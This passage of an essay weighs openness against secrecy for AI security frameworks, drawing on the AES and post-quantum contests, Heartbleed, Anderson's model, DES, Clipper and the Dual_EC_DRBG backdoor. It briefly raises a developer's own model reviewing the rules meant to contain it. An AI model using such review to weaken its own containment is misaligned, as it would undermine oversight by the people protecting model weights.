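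How well secrecy protects a test of an AI model depends on how examiners use the test. If officials run a set of questions only once, on their own machines, developers have little chance to learn what it contains. If officials use the same questions on every new model and send developers detailed scores, the developers learn a little more each time.

Many people may read rules and catalogues of controls, but reading a rule doesn't test a defence. How long these documents stay secret depends mostly on how many people hold copies. The White House limited that number by not letting companies copy its framework. A catalogue that every developer, supplier and auditor must follow would need far more copies, making it about as hard to keep secret as the codebooks that Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to give up.

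## Whether public review finds flaws before attackers do

A catalogue with hundreds of holders will probably reach hostile readers eventually. Publishing it from the start gives friendly readers the same chance to look for mistakes. The best evidence of how often friendly readers find mistakes first is from the public contests in which NIST has chosen cryptographic standards since 1997.

### The contest for AES

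By the mid-1990s the Data Encryption Standard, which protected bank transfers and unclassified government files, was near the end of its useful life. Its key had only 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours. The government had offered a secret cipher, Skipjack, inside a chip called Clipper that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts studied Skipjack at the government's request and judged it strong, but they persuaded few people, and the chip sold poorly. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021) writes that he and his colleagues at NIST concluded from this episode that a cipher the government designed, checked and proposed by itself would struggle to win acceptance.

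NIST therefore asked the world's cryptographers to compete. In January 1997 it published draft rules and invited comments, before anyone had submitted a cipher. At a workshop that April, participants discussed key lengths, which people had argued about for 20 years under the old standard. The final call, in September, required each team to supply a full specification and working code, and to let everyone use the cipher for free if it won. NIST would weigh security above speed, memory use, licensing, flexibility and simplicity.

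Teams submitted 21 ciphers to NIST's competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, and 15 of the submissions were complete. The designers came from 12 countries and included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and a company in Costa Rica. In August 1998 about 200 cryptographers met in California to question the designers, and some in the audience proposed attacks. Reviewers then had until April 1999 to send NIST their findings.

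*Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15 candidates. One attack broke LOKI97 with about 2⁵⁶ known messages, far less work than trying every key. For one in every 256 of the Hasty Pudding Cipher's 128-bit keys, about a billion other keys encrypted messages in exactly the same way. NIST confirmed both faults, along with an attack on Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA. Within eight months, reviewers whom NIST did not pay had reported serious problems in five designs that their creators thought fit to protect government data for decades.

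At a second conference, in Rome, attendees filled in a feedback sheet. Rijndael, a Belgian cipher, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97 got one in favour and 86 against. The vote had no official force, but in August 1999 NIST chose the same five ciphers that had been most popular in Rome as its finalists. The other four finalists were RC6, MARS, Serpent and Twofish, which Schneier had helped design.

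During the second round, NIST received 37 papers and 136 sets of comments, and nobody broke any of the finalists. Reviewers could attack only simplified versions. These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds. Cryptographers estimate a cipher's security margin by comparing its total rounds with the number an attacker can defeat. If a cipher has 12 rounds and would need 10 to resist known attacks, its margin is 20%.

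NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published its reasons, along with points against the winner. In *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2000) wrote that MARS, Serpent and Twofish appeared to have high security margins, while Rijndael's was only adequate. Some reviewers also feared that Rijndael's mathematical structure might lead to attacks. NIST chose Rijndael because it ran fast on almost any equipment, needed little memory, and was among the easiest to defend against attackers who measure a device's timing or power use.

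NIST also explained why it had turned down suggestions. It rejected a scoring formula because nobody agreed on how to weight the criteria. Several commenters wanted extra rounds in Rijndael, and at the last conference representatives of all four rival teams named it their second choice, provided it had at least 18 rounds. It had 10 to 14, depending on key length. NIST kept the original number, partly because commenters disagreed about how many to add and partly because a change would have made much of the performance testing out of date. NIST published the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001, according to its *AES Development*.

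### Why AES was trusted abroad

During the contest NIST heard a rumour that Europeans expected MARS to win because its designer, IBM, was American and had worked with the government on the old standard. Choosing a Belgian cipher countered that suspicion better than any assurance could have. Foreigners had also taken part at every stage, commenting on the rules, attacking American entries and reading one another's comments on NIST's website. The NSA could have entered a cipher but did not. Smid thought an NSA victory would have made the contest look like a sham.

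Vendors responded quickly to AES. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) quotes NIST's Edward Roback saying that vendors "all want to be first" to have AES products evaluated, a change from the Clipper years. The designers of secure Wi-Fi adopted AES, and so did the international standards body ISO, which had once decided that ciphers were not suitable for standardization. AES also kept its users after 2013, when many cryptographers lost confidence in NIST over a different standard.

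Openness may not be the only reason foreign companies adopted AES. It was also free, fast and required for much US government business, so many would have adopted it anyway. Smid, who helped run the contest, also has an interest in its reputation. But Clipper is a useful comparison. Its cipher, Skipjack, was also sound and had official backing, yet companies feared that foreign customers would refuse products containing the chip. The comparison is imperfect, since those customers objected to the American government's access to keys as well as to the cipher's secrecy.

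NIST relied on the NSA for expert analysis during the contest, and worried that the agency might report a classified weakness in a candidate cipher. NIST would then have had to reject the cipher without explaining why. The two agencies discussed this problem, found no good solution, and went ahead hoping it would not arise. It didn't, but an open review of AI security rules would face the same problem if the NSA knew of an attack it wanted to keep secret.

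### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

NIST used the same approach for ciphers that can resist quantum computers. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains that a large enough quantum computer could forge the digital signatures that messaging programs and web browsers now use to check who sent a message. NIST called for replacements in 2016 and received 69 acceptable entries. Two of the most prominent failed in 2022, after years of examination, and a candidate in a follow-up contest failed in 2026.

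| Design | Stage when it failed | Time to run the attack | Time to discover the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Finalist, 2022 | 53 hours on a laptop, on average | Not recorded |
| SIKE | Fourth round, 2022 | About an hour on one processor core | Not recorded |
| HAWK | Third round of a later contest, 2026 | Still impractical for larger keys | 60 hours of work by an AI model |

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens showed how to calculate the secret key from the public key at the lowest security level Rainbow's designers had proposed. Longer keys would have resisted his attack but made the scheme slower and its signatures larger. NIST left Rainbow out when it announced its first choices in July 2022.

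SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was broken more severely. Its underlying idea had been public since 2011, and NIST had just advanced it to a fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published their attack. They used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The theorem was in print before anyone invented SIKE, but few people knew both its area of mathematics and the one behind SIKE well enough to connect them. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on some live web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

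HAWK is a signature scheme that researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch mathematics institute CWI helped to develop. Its security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are different forms of the same grid. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but not whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one, at a cost of about $100,000, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

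The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still safe in practice, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treated the discovery as both a setback and a sign of AI's promise.

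In all three cases, reviewers found the flaw before the design was in wide use. An attacker who broke Rainbow first would have gained little, because almost nobody was using it. By contrast, phones had included GEA-1 for about two decades before researchers published a full analysis of its weakness. These cases give a strong reason to publish a design before adopting it, but a weaker reason to publish one already in use.

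Rainbow and SIKE each went more than a decade before anyone published a fatal attack, so a few years without one is weak evidence that a design is secure. If NIST had run a shorter contest, or Castryck and Decru had worked on something else, companies might have built SIKE into their products. Open review reduced that risk in the post-quantum contests because NIST took years to decide and kept several unrelated designs under consideration.

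### Heartbleed

Reviewers had reason to attack the AES candidates, because rival teams wanted to win and breaking a well-known cipher makes a young researcher's reputation. Maintaining ordinary security software offers fewer rewards, and the Heartbleed bug showed that a flaw can go unnoticed in widely used software when very few people read the code.

OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the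 server's secret keys.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, sat in publicly readable code for two years. One of OpenSSL's own developers had reviewed and approved the code. Engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently in spring 2014, when about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Within days of the announcement, someone used it to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After the flaw was announced, technology companies pledged millions to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

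Heartbleed was a programming error in OpenSSL, whose ciphers were sound. An AI security framework can fail in the same way. A company might adopt a well-reviewed rule that limits how fast data can leave its servers, but misconfigure one server. Reviewers who had only the published rule would never see the error.

### Anderson's symmetry

Attackers can read published code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped design Serpent, tried to work out whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. He used a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

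Suppose that a large program contains many flaws. Flaw *i* shows up in an hour of random testing with a small probability *E*ᵢ, so the chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* hours is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Adding up the flaws gives the rate *E* at which further testing will reveal one:

*E* = Σ *E*ᵢ e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

After *t* hours of testing, the failure rate is approximately *K*/*t*, where the constant *K* depends on the quality of the original code. The approximation works because testers have by then removed most of the flaws that show up more often than once in *t* hours, and the rarer ones remain. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the failure rate.

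If defenders have tested a program with *K* = 2 for 10,000 hours and its code is public, the rate is 2/10,000 flaws per hour, so an attacker needs about 5,000 hours to find one. If neither side can see the code and every flaw takes five times as long to find, the defenders' 10,000 hours accomplish only as much as 2,000 hours with the code. An attacker who could read the code would then need about 1,000 hours to find a flaw. Without it, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again 5,000 hours. Opening the program speeds up both sides equally, so the attacker's time to find a flaw stays the same.

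The two effects do not cancel if only the defenders can read the code. If insiders test for 10,000 hours with the code, an attacker without it needs 25,000 hours to find a flaw. To do as well by publishing, the owner would have to raise total friendly testing to 50,000 hours. On these assumptions, publication improves security only if it multiplies friendly review by more than secrecy slows the attacker. Anderson thought the insiders' advantage would soon disappear in commercial software, because tens of thousands of customers trying out an early release do far more testing than a few dozen employees. An AI company's data centre does not have large numbers of customers testing its defences.

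The result caused some concern among people who took it to mean that openness never matters. Anderson replied in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the theorem is useful mainly for identifying the conditions that do matter. The theorem assumes that a system has many independent flaws, and that people discover them at random and fix them immediately, but real systems break each of these assumptions.

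Repairs are often slow. IBM once fixed faults in its mainframe software only the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team gave one manufacturer a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Customers also put off installing repairs that might stop a critical system from working. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded from such delays that if a program has a huge number of independent flaws, removing one barely protects those who install the repair, while announcing it makes everyone else easy to attack.

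The number and skill of the reviewers matter too. Around 2004, Windows and the open-source system Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If the code and the users' testing had been equally good for both systems, Windows should have been far more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux had better code, more effective testing or both.

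Very rare flaws favour the attacker whether or not the system is open. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is one in a thousand.

Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For about 20 years, banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards, and few people outside the payments industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. An AI safeguard could fail in a similar way if one successful trick leads attackers to many variations.

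### AI reviewers

The HAWK result suggests that people can increasingly buy expert attention, which was scarce in every case so far. The model's supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. At $100,000 per design, the same amount of work on all 15 AES candidates would have cost NIST $1.5 million.

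The same model did not break AES itself, but it sped up the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on an independent cryptography blog, called the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality". The model also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an international standard for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Earlier attacks on that many rounds needed far more computation than any computer could perform.

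AI reviewers can neglect a target for the same reasons as human ones. At first the model would not work seriously on AES, on the grounds that so many people had already studied it. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. In the HAWK project, one copy of the model dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before a second copy made the idea work.

Checking the results has become the slow part. The model took a week to find its attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They could check the HAWK attack faster by running it. Anthropic also says that models now find software bugs faster than people can sort, confirm and repair them. HAWK's designers could respond in a day because it had no users, but the operator of a TETRA radio network that is already in use can't respond that quickly.

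In Anderson's model, speeding up attackers and defenders equally makes no difference in the long run. If both work ten times as fast, the defenders' 10,000 hours count as 100,000, and the attacker must do the equivalent of 50,000 hours of searching at the old speed, which still takes 5,000 hours. The danger comes during the transition, when a system tested for 10,000 hours at the old speed faces attackers who can find a flaw in 500. Its owner has to review it again with the new tools before somebody else does, and repair what the review finds.

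Defenders may get a head start if they have better models. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the HAWK attack, and it had shown its results to the US government and companies in advance. Such a lead lasts only until a rival has a comparable model, so it is most useful for flaws that defenders can fix quickly.

Capable AI reviewers also weaken one argument for publishing. An organisation that once needed outsiders to find its mistakes can now have a model review a secret design internally. In the example above, insiders who did this would increase their lead over attackers who could not see the design. But the organisation would still choose what to show the model, check the answers and decide whether to act on them, whereas the outsiders who broke HAWK had no reason to protect it.

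### Who would review an AI security framework

Even in cryptography, publishing a document did not attract enough reviewers by itself. NIST held its first AES workshop at its own offices in Maryland. Only 73 people came, and few were academic cryptographers, who usually lacked the money or inclination to travel to government workshops. NIST then held its conferences alongside ones these researchers already attended, and about 200 people came to the next meeting. NIST also gave reviewers a precise target. Anyone who found a faster way to recover the key had clearly beaten the cipher and could publish a paper about it.

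Most of an AI security framework cannot be tested on paper. A reader can calculate whether a limit on outgoing data would delay a thief for 28 years, but someone would have to test a rule about background checks on a real company, with its permission. The most likely volunteers therefore differ for each part of the framework. Academics and security firms could attack published safeguards, and hardware specialists could examine the chips that protect model weights. Rival AI companies could judge whether a catalogue of controls is workable, though they may prefer the rules that cost them least. Few independent people can assess defences against a major intelligence service.

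AI models could serve as cheap additional reviewers. A model could compare the 43 controls in the SL5 draft with RAND's list of ways to steal weights and look for methods that no control covers. It could not find out whether guards actually check badges at night. Having a developer's own model review the rules for containing it would also create a conflict of interest.

NIST and the SL5 Task Force could attract more reviewers by paying them or by setting up a test installation for people to attack. They could also publish the comments they receive and explain which ones they reject, as happened in the AES contest. By early December 2026, neither appeared to have done this for the SL5 draft or NIST's draft on data centres, so outsiders could not tell whether reviewers had found any mistakes.

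## Whether outsiders can trust a standard whose reasoning is secret

When NIST chose the algorithm for AES, it published its reasons, including the arguments against that algorithm. Governments have also issued cryptographic standards without explaining them. Reviewers can still study such a design, but they have to guess whether an odd feature is a precaution, a compromise or a deliberate weakness.

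The NSA had a part in four standards between the 1970s and 2006 whose reasoning was kept secret. Most of what the NSA and its partners withheld has since become known, so we can now compare outsiders' suspicions with the facts.

| Standard | What the government withheld | What outsiders eventually learned | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES cipher, 1977 | Reasons for its internal tables and its short key | The tables resisted an attack that was then secret; the NSA had pressed for the short key | 17 years for the tables, longer for the key |
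| Clipper chip, 1993 | The Skipjack cipher and details of the police access system | The cipher was sound, but users could disable the access | 5 years for the cipher, 1 year for the access |
| NIST elliptic curves, 2000 | Where the starting numbers came from | An ordinary random-number routine | 26 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator, 2006 | Where two constants came from | An NSA backdoor | 7 years |

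### DES and its short key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. The Bureau employed no cryptographers, and the NSA judged the entries. According to Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), the NSA did not enter a cipher of its own because it did not want to expose its design methods. The Bureau chose a modified IBM cipher, published the complete algorithm in 1975, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It did not explain the choice of key length or the contents of eight tables inside the cipher.

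Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, had been wondering what the NSA would do about a national encryption standard. A strong standard would stop the agency from reading messages, but endorsing a weak one would disgrace it if anyone noticed. When the proposal appeared, he thought it resolved this dilemma, because the cipher might be sound but its 56-bit key was short enough for a rich organisation to find by trying every possibility. Diffie (1998) recalled in his *Foreword to Cracking DES* that he first estimated a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their objection in 1977, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million and one day.

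The National Bureau of Standards held two workshops on DES in 1976. At one, it asked specialists to consider how to build a machine that could recover DES keys. At the other, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke reported, outside experts discussed the cipher's mathematics. The key stayed at 56 bits. Allegations that the NSA had interfered improperly led to a Senate inquiry, but the inquiry was classified, and the public got only the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

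Diffie and Hellman were right about the key. An internal NSA history, which became public decades later, confirmed that the agency had pressured IBM into a 56-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits. The extra eight bits would have multiplied an attacker's work by 256.

The cost of searching for a DES key kept falling. In 1993 Michael Wiener, an engineer at a Canadian telephone company, designed a machine that would find a key every three hours for under $1 million. The NSA later estimated that a search would take up to 453 days on a Cray supercomputer, but Blaze and Diffie replied that supercomputers were a poor and expensive choice for the job. The argument ended in July 1998, when a machine found a key in 56 hours. A small American team built it from more than 1,800 custom chips for less than $250,000, and it tested about 90 billion keys a second, according to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key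 Search Completed*. At that speed it could try every DES key in about nine days, though trying every 64-bit key would have taken more than six years.

The critics were right, but that did little to help users, who had a 56-bit standard for over 20 years. Diffie expected many of them to keep using it even after 1998 because they had spent so much on the equipment.

### The S-boxes

The other suspicion about DES concerned its eight S-boxes, tables that each take in six bits and give out four. They are the only part of the cipher that a codebreaker can't describe with simple linear equations, so its security depends on them. Nobody outside the project knew why the tables contained these particular numbers, and many people suspected a trapdoor.

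Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, finally explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that researchers outside IBM and the government discovered and named only in the late 1980s.

The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they don't. Both messages meet the same key bits *k*, so the key drops out when the attacker compares them:

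(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows what difference enters an S-box without knowing the key. If the S-box usually turns that difference into one output difference, the attacker can predict the difference that will enter the next round, and the round after that. Pairs of messages that follow the predicted path to the end reveal bits of the key.

IBM chose tables that make such predictions unreliable. Any input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and the team allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. Each S-box on the path therefore multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by at most a quarter, and ten of them reduce it to roughly one in a million at best. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes. As a result, the attack on DES is impractical, because the victim's equipment would have to encrypt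 about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice.

After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept these rules secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Coppersmith wrote that they were concealing "hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses". He was defending his own work, but the tables were public, so anybody could check that they obeyed the rules. Researchers had already worked out several of the rules by studying the tables. Biham and Shamir, who described the attack publicly in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported that the IBM team had kept it secret for 18 years.

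The critics were thus right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes. They could prove their point about the key in 1977 because the government had published the algorithm, and counting keys requires no knowledge of the designers' motives. Outsiders could not clear the S-boxes of suspicion until they had rediscovered the attack, and publication helped them do that too. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, includes the judgment that DES did more than anything else to stimulate the study of codebreaking, because it finally gave researchers a serious algorithm to work on.

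### Clipper and its five reviewers

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The US government feared that criminals would buy it, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to a new chip, Clipper, and agreed to buy many of the devices. The government announced Clipper in April 1993. The chip used the NSA's secret cipher Skipjack, with an 80-bit key.

Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held one part of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. The permanent key was used to encrypt the call's key. The checksum was a number calculated from other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false block. The chip encrypted the whole block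 with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Police who intercepted a call could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the permanent key, and decrypt the call.

Critics wondered why they should trust a secret cipher from an agency that broke ciphers. The government hoped that five outside reviewers would reassure them by reporting publicly on the cipher, Skipjack, without revealing how it worked. Six other experts had declined NIST's invitation. Of the five who accepted, Walter Tuchman had worked on DES at IBM, and David Maher was an engineer at AT&T, which was selling a product that used Skipjack.

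Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) first met on 21 June and published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on 28 July. They said they did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, which would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. They also ran their own tests, with NSA staff helping to program them on an NSA computer. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Because Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, they calculated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to the cost of doing the same for DES in 1993, if computing costs halved every 18 months.

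The reviewers also concluded that Skipjack would stay secure if its design leaked. They gave two other reasons for keeping the design classified. A manufacturer could use it to sell devices with Skipjack's protection but no police access, and foreign governments could learn techniques that the NSA used in its own ciphers. Secrecy on these grounds protected the government's ability to listen but did not make Clipper users safer.

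The five reviewers postponed their report on the rest of the system, parts of which were still being designed, and the system failed in the portion they had not yet reported on.

### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

When Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, he and a colleague posted a sober summary of an NSA briefing online. The agency then invited him to its headquarters and lent him an email encryption card containing a relative of the Clipper chip. To his surprise, the agency also agreed that he could publish whatever he found. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes his work with the card.

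Matt Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without giving the police access. The card would not decrypt a message until it had received a valid access field, and it rejected a field if he changed even one bit. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it couldn't verify the serial number or the encrypted call key. It had to rely on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values.

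A random block of 128 bits would therefore pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Blaze could test random blocks on his own card until it accepted one, then send that block with his message. The recipient's unmodified device would decrypt the message normally, but police who intercepted it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

In June 1994, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* fairly pointed out that the trick did not expose anybody's messages to eavesdroppers, and that the search took 28 minutes by Blaze's own draft estimate, too long to wait before a phone call. That delay matters much less for email, though, which is what his card was for. NIST added that government researchers had already known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. Clipper's critics would have wanted to know this a year earlier, because police access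 was the government's whole argument for the chip.

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated their first observations after a few hours' work and a further note, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, within a week. They found that small changes could ruin the cipher. *Initial observations on skipjack* describes an efficient attack on a version with only three of its 320 XOR operations removed. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) later showed how to recover keys from a version with 31 of the 32 rounds faster than by trying every possible key.

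The full cipher withstood that attack, so the five reviewers had been right. But Skipjack has only the minimum number of rounds needed to resist it. Readers of the declassified design can't tell whether the NSA knew about the attack and chose that number precisely or was lucky.

### Two jobs in one agency

When NIST asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, 318 of the 320 it received were hostile. It approved the standard anyway, in February 1994. Cryptographers concluded that NIST had ignored the comments, not knowing that some of its own staff had also objected.

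Congress tried to put civilian standards under civilian control with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for protecting ordinary government computers and told it to use the NSA for technical advice. Two years later the agencies signed a memorandum that gave the NSA much more power. Under it, a working group with three members from each agency would discuss proposed standards, and disputes could go to the secretaries of defence and commerce. Kostyuk and Landau argue that the Defense Department, with its national-security mission, was very likely to win such a dispute. NSA members overrode their NIST colleagues on Clipper and on a standard for digital signatures.

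The NSA's contact for the working group was supposed to be its deputy director for information security, but the agency had filled that position with someone from its eavesdropping side. In 1997, the year NIST opened the AES contest, Brian Snow from the defensive side became co-chair. The public could not see these appointments at the time, so when the NSA recommended a design, outsiders did not know whether the people behind the recommendation worked on protecting messages or on reading them.

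### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

Every encryption key begins as a random number. Computers collect a little randomness from physical processes and use a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a generator based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get another. Adding *s* copies of a point *Q* gives the point *sQ*. A computer can do this quickly, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *Q* and *sQ*.

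The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, and at each step it does two things:

- it outputs a number taken from the point *sQ*;
- it takes its next secret number from the point *sP*.

An eavesdropper who sees the output can reconstruct *sQ* but cannot find *s*, and so cannot calculate *sP*. The designer of the standard may be able to. Suppose the designer chose *Q* first, picked a number *d*, and set *P* = *dQ*. Then

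*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and the designer only has to multiply the reconstructed point by *d* to learn the generator's next secret number. If *d* is 5 and *s* is 7, for example, the output reveals the point 7*Q*. The designer doesn't know that the multiplier was 7, but multiplying by 5 gives 35*Q*, which is the same point as 7*P*. From then on the designer can predict every number the generator will produce. (The real generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the designer has to test about 65,000 possible points, which a computer can do quickly.)

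Outsiders can't work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, or even tell whether anyone knows it. Only a convincing account of how the NSA chose the points could have settled whether anyone did. A NIST researcher asked for one and learned that the NSA had said not to discuss it.

### How it became a standard

The NSA first took the generator to ANSI, an American standards body whose fees keep most universities out, and to ISO, which admits only national standards bodies. Few academic cryptographers had therefore examined it before it reached a NIST workshop in 2004. They were unenthusiastic. The generator was thousands of times slower than some alternatives, and in 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was not quite random. The Canadian company Certicom had filed a patent application in 2005 that covered the backdoor, but did not draw attention to it.

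NIST, which had four cryptographers, looked into the concerns about Dual_EC_DRBG and found no evidence that anyone had corrupted the generator. It did not examine whether corruption was possible, which would have led to a different answer. The NSA said that worried users could choose their own points, and that it needed an approved standard for devices already in use. NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four generators.

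In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible backdoor in a short conference talk. They had shown that the designer could know *d* but had not shown that the NSA knew it, and the standard stayed in force for six more years. The generator was slow, and it might have done little harm if few people had used it. But the NSA reportedly paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a popular toolkit for programmers.

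In September 2013, newspapers published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in which the agency described inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption and influencing standards. Suspicion immediately fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST. Within five days, NIST reopened the standard for comment and advised people to stop using the generator, which it withdrew in April 2014. The evidence that the NSA planted a back door is strong, although nobody has published *d*, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output.

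The network-equipment maker Juniper had also built Dual_EC_DRBG into its firewalls, apparently at the request of the Defense Department. Bloomberg reported that in 2012 hackers with links to the Chinese government altered the generator's constants in Juniper's software. They could then decrypt customers' traffic without discovering the NSA's number, because they had substituted a point of their own and could know its relation to the other point. An intruder would have found it much harder to hide such a change in a generator that had no place for a backdoor.

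### Why cryptographers still work with NIST

NIST had approved a backdoored standard despite experts' warnings, yet within two years leading cryptographers were attending its workshop on quantum-resistant ciphers. They later sent it 82 designs from 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau interviewed some of these cryptographers to find out why they were willing to work with NIST.

NIST changed how it worked after asking outside experts to review what had gone wrong. One of them, Ronald Rivest, who co-invented the RSA cipher, recommended that all communication with the NSA about standards be in writing and on the public record. NIST adopted a narrower version in 2016. It accepts proposed contributions to standards only in writing, and it names the NSA if the agency helps design a standard, though it may not be able to name the individuals. By 2019 NIST had also more than tripled its number of cryptographers,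 so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself.

The AES contest had also earned NIST goodwill. Steve Lipner, a security specialist who had advised the government for years, thought NIST had been caught up in the affair but had not caused it. Daniel Bernstein, who had fought the export rules in the 1990s, however, thought NIST issued standards too fast for proper review, and he suspected that it still had private channels to the NSA.

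Finally, cryptographers had no better alternative to NIST, because no other organisation had the staff, legal role and international following to run such contests. One senior cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that if NIST chose his algorithm, people would use it all over the world. Participation is therefore an imperfect measure of trust. But the contests also reduced the need to trust NIST's staff, since anybody could attack the candidate algorithms and read the reasons for the choice.

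### The seeds of the NIST curves

Dual_EC_DRBG also damaged confidence in an older set of constants. In 2000 NIST published several elliptic curves, which now protect much of the web. The designers made each one by running an arbitrary string of 160 bits, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can control the output. The output determined part of the curve's equation. This was supposed to show that nobody had picked the curve for a hidden flaw.

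Publishing the seed used to generate an elliptic curve does not quite show that the curve was chosen without a hidden weakness. Somebody who knew of a rare weakness could try seeds until one produced a weak curve, then publish only that seed. The NSA supplied the seeds for NIST's curves and did not explain where they came from.

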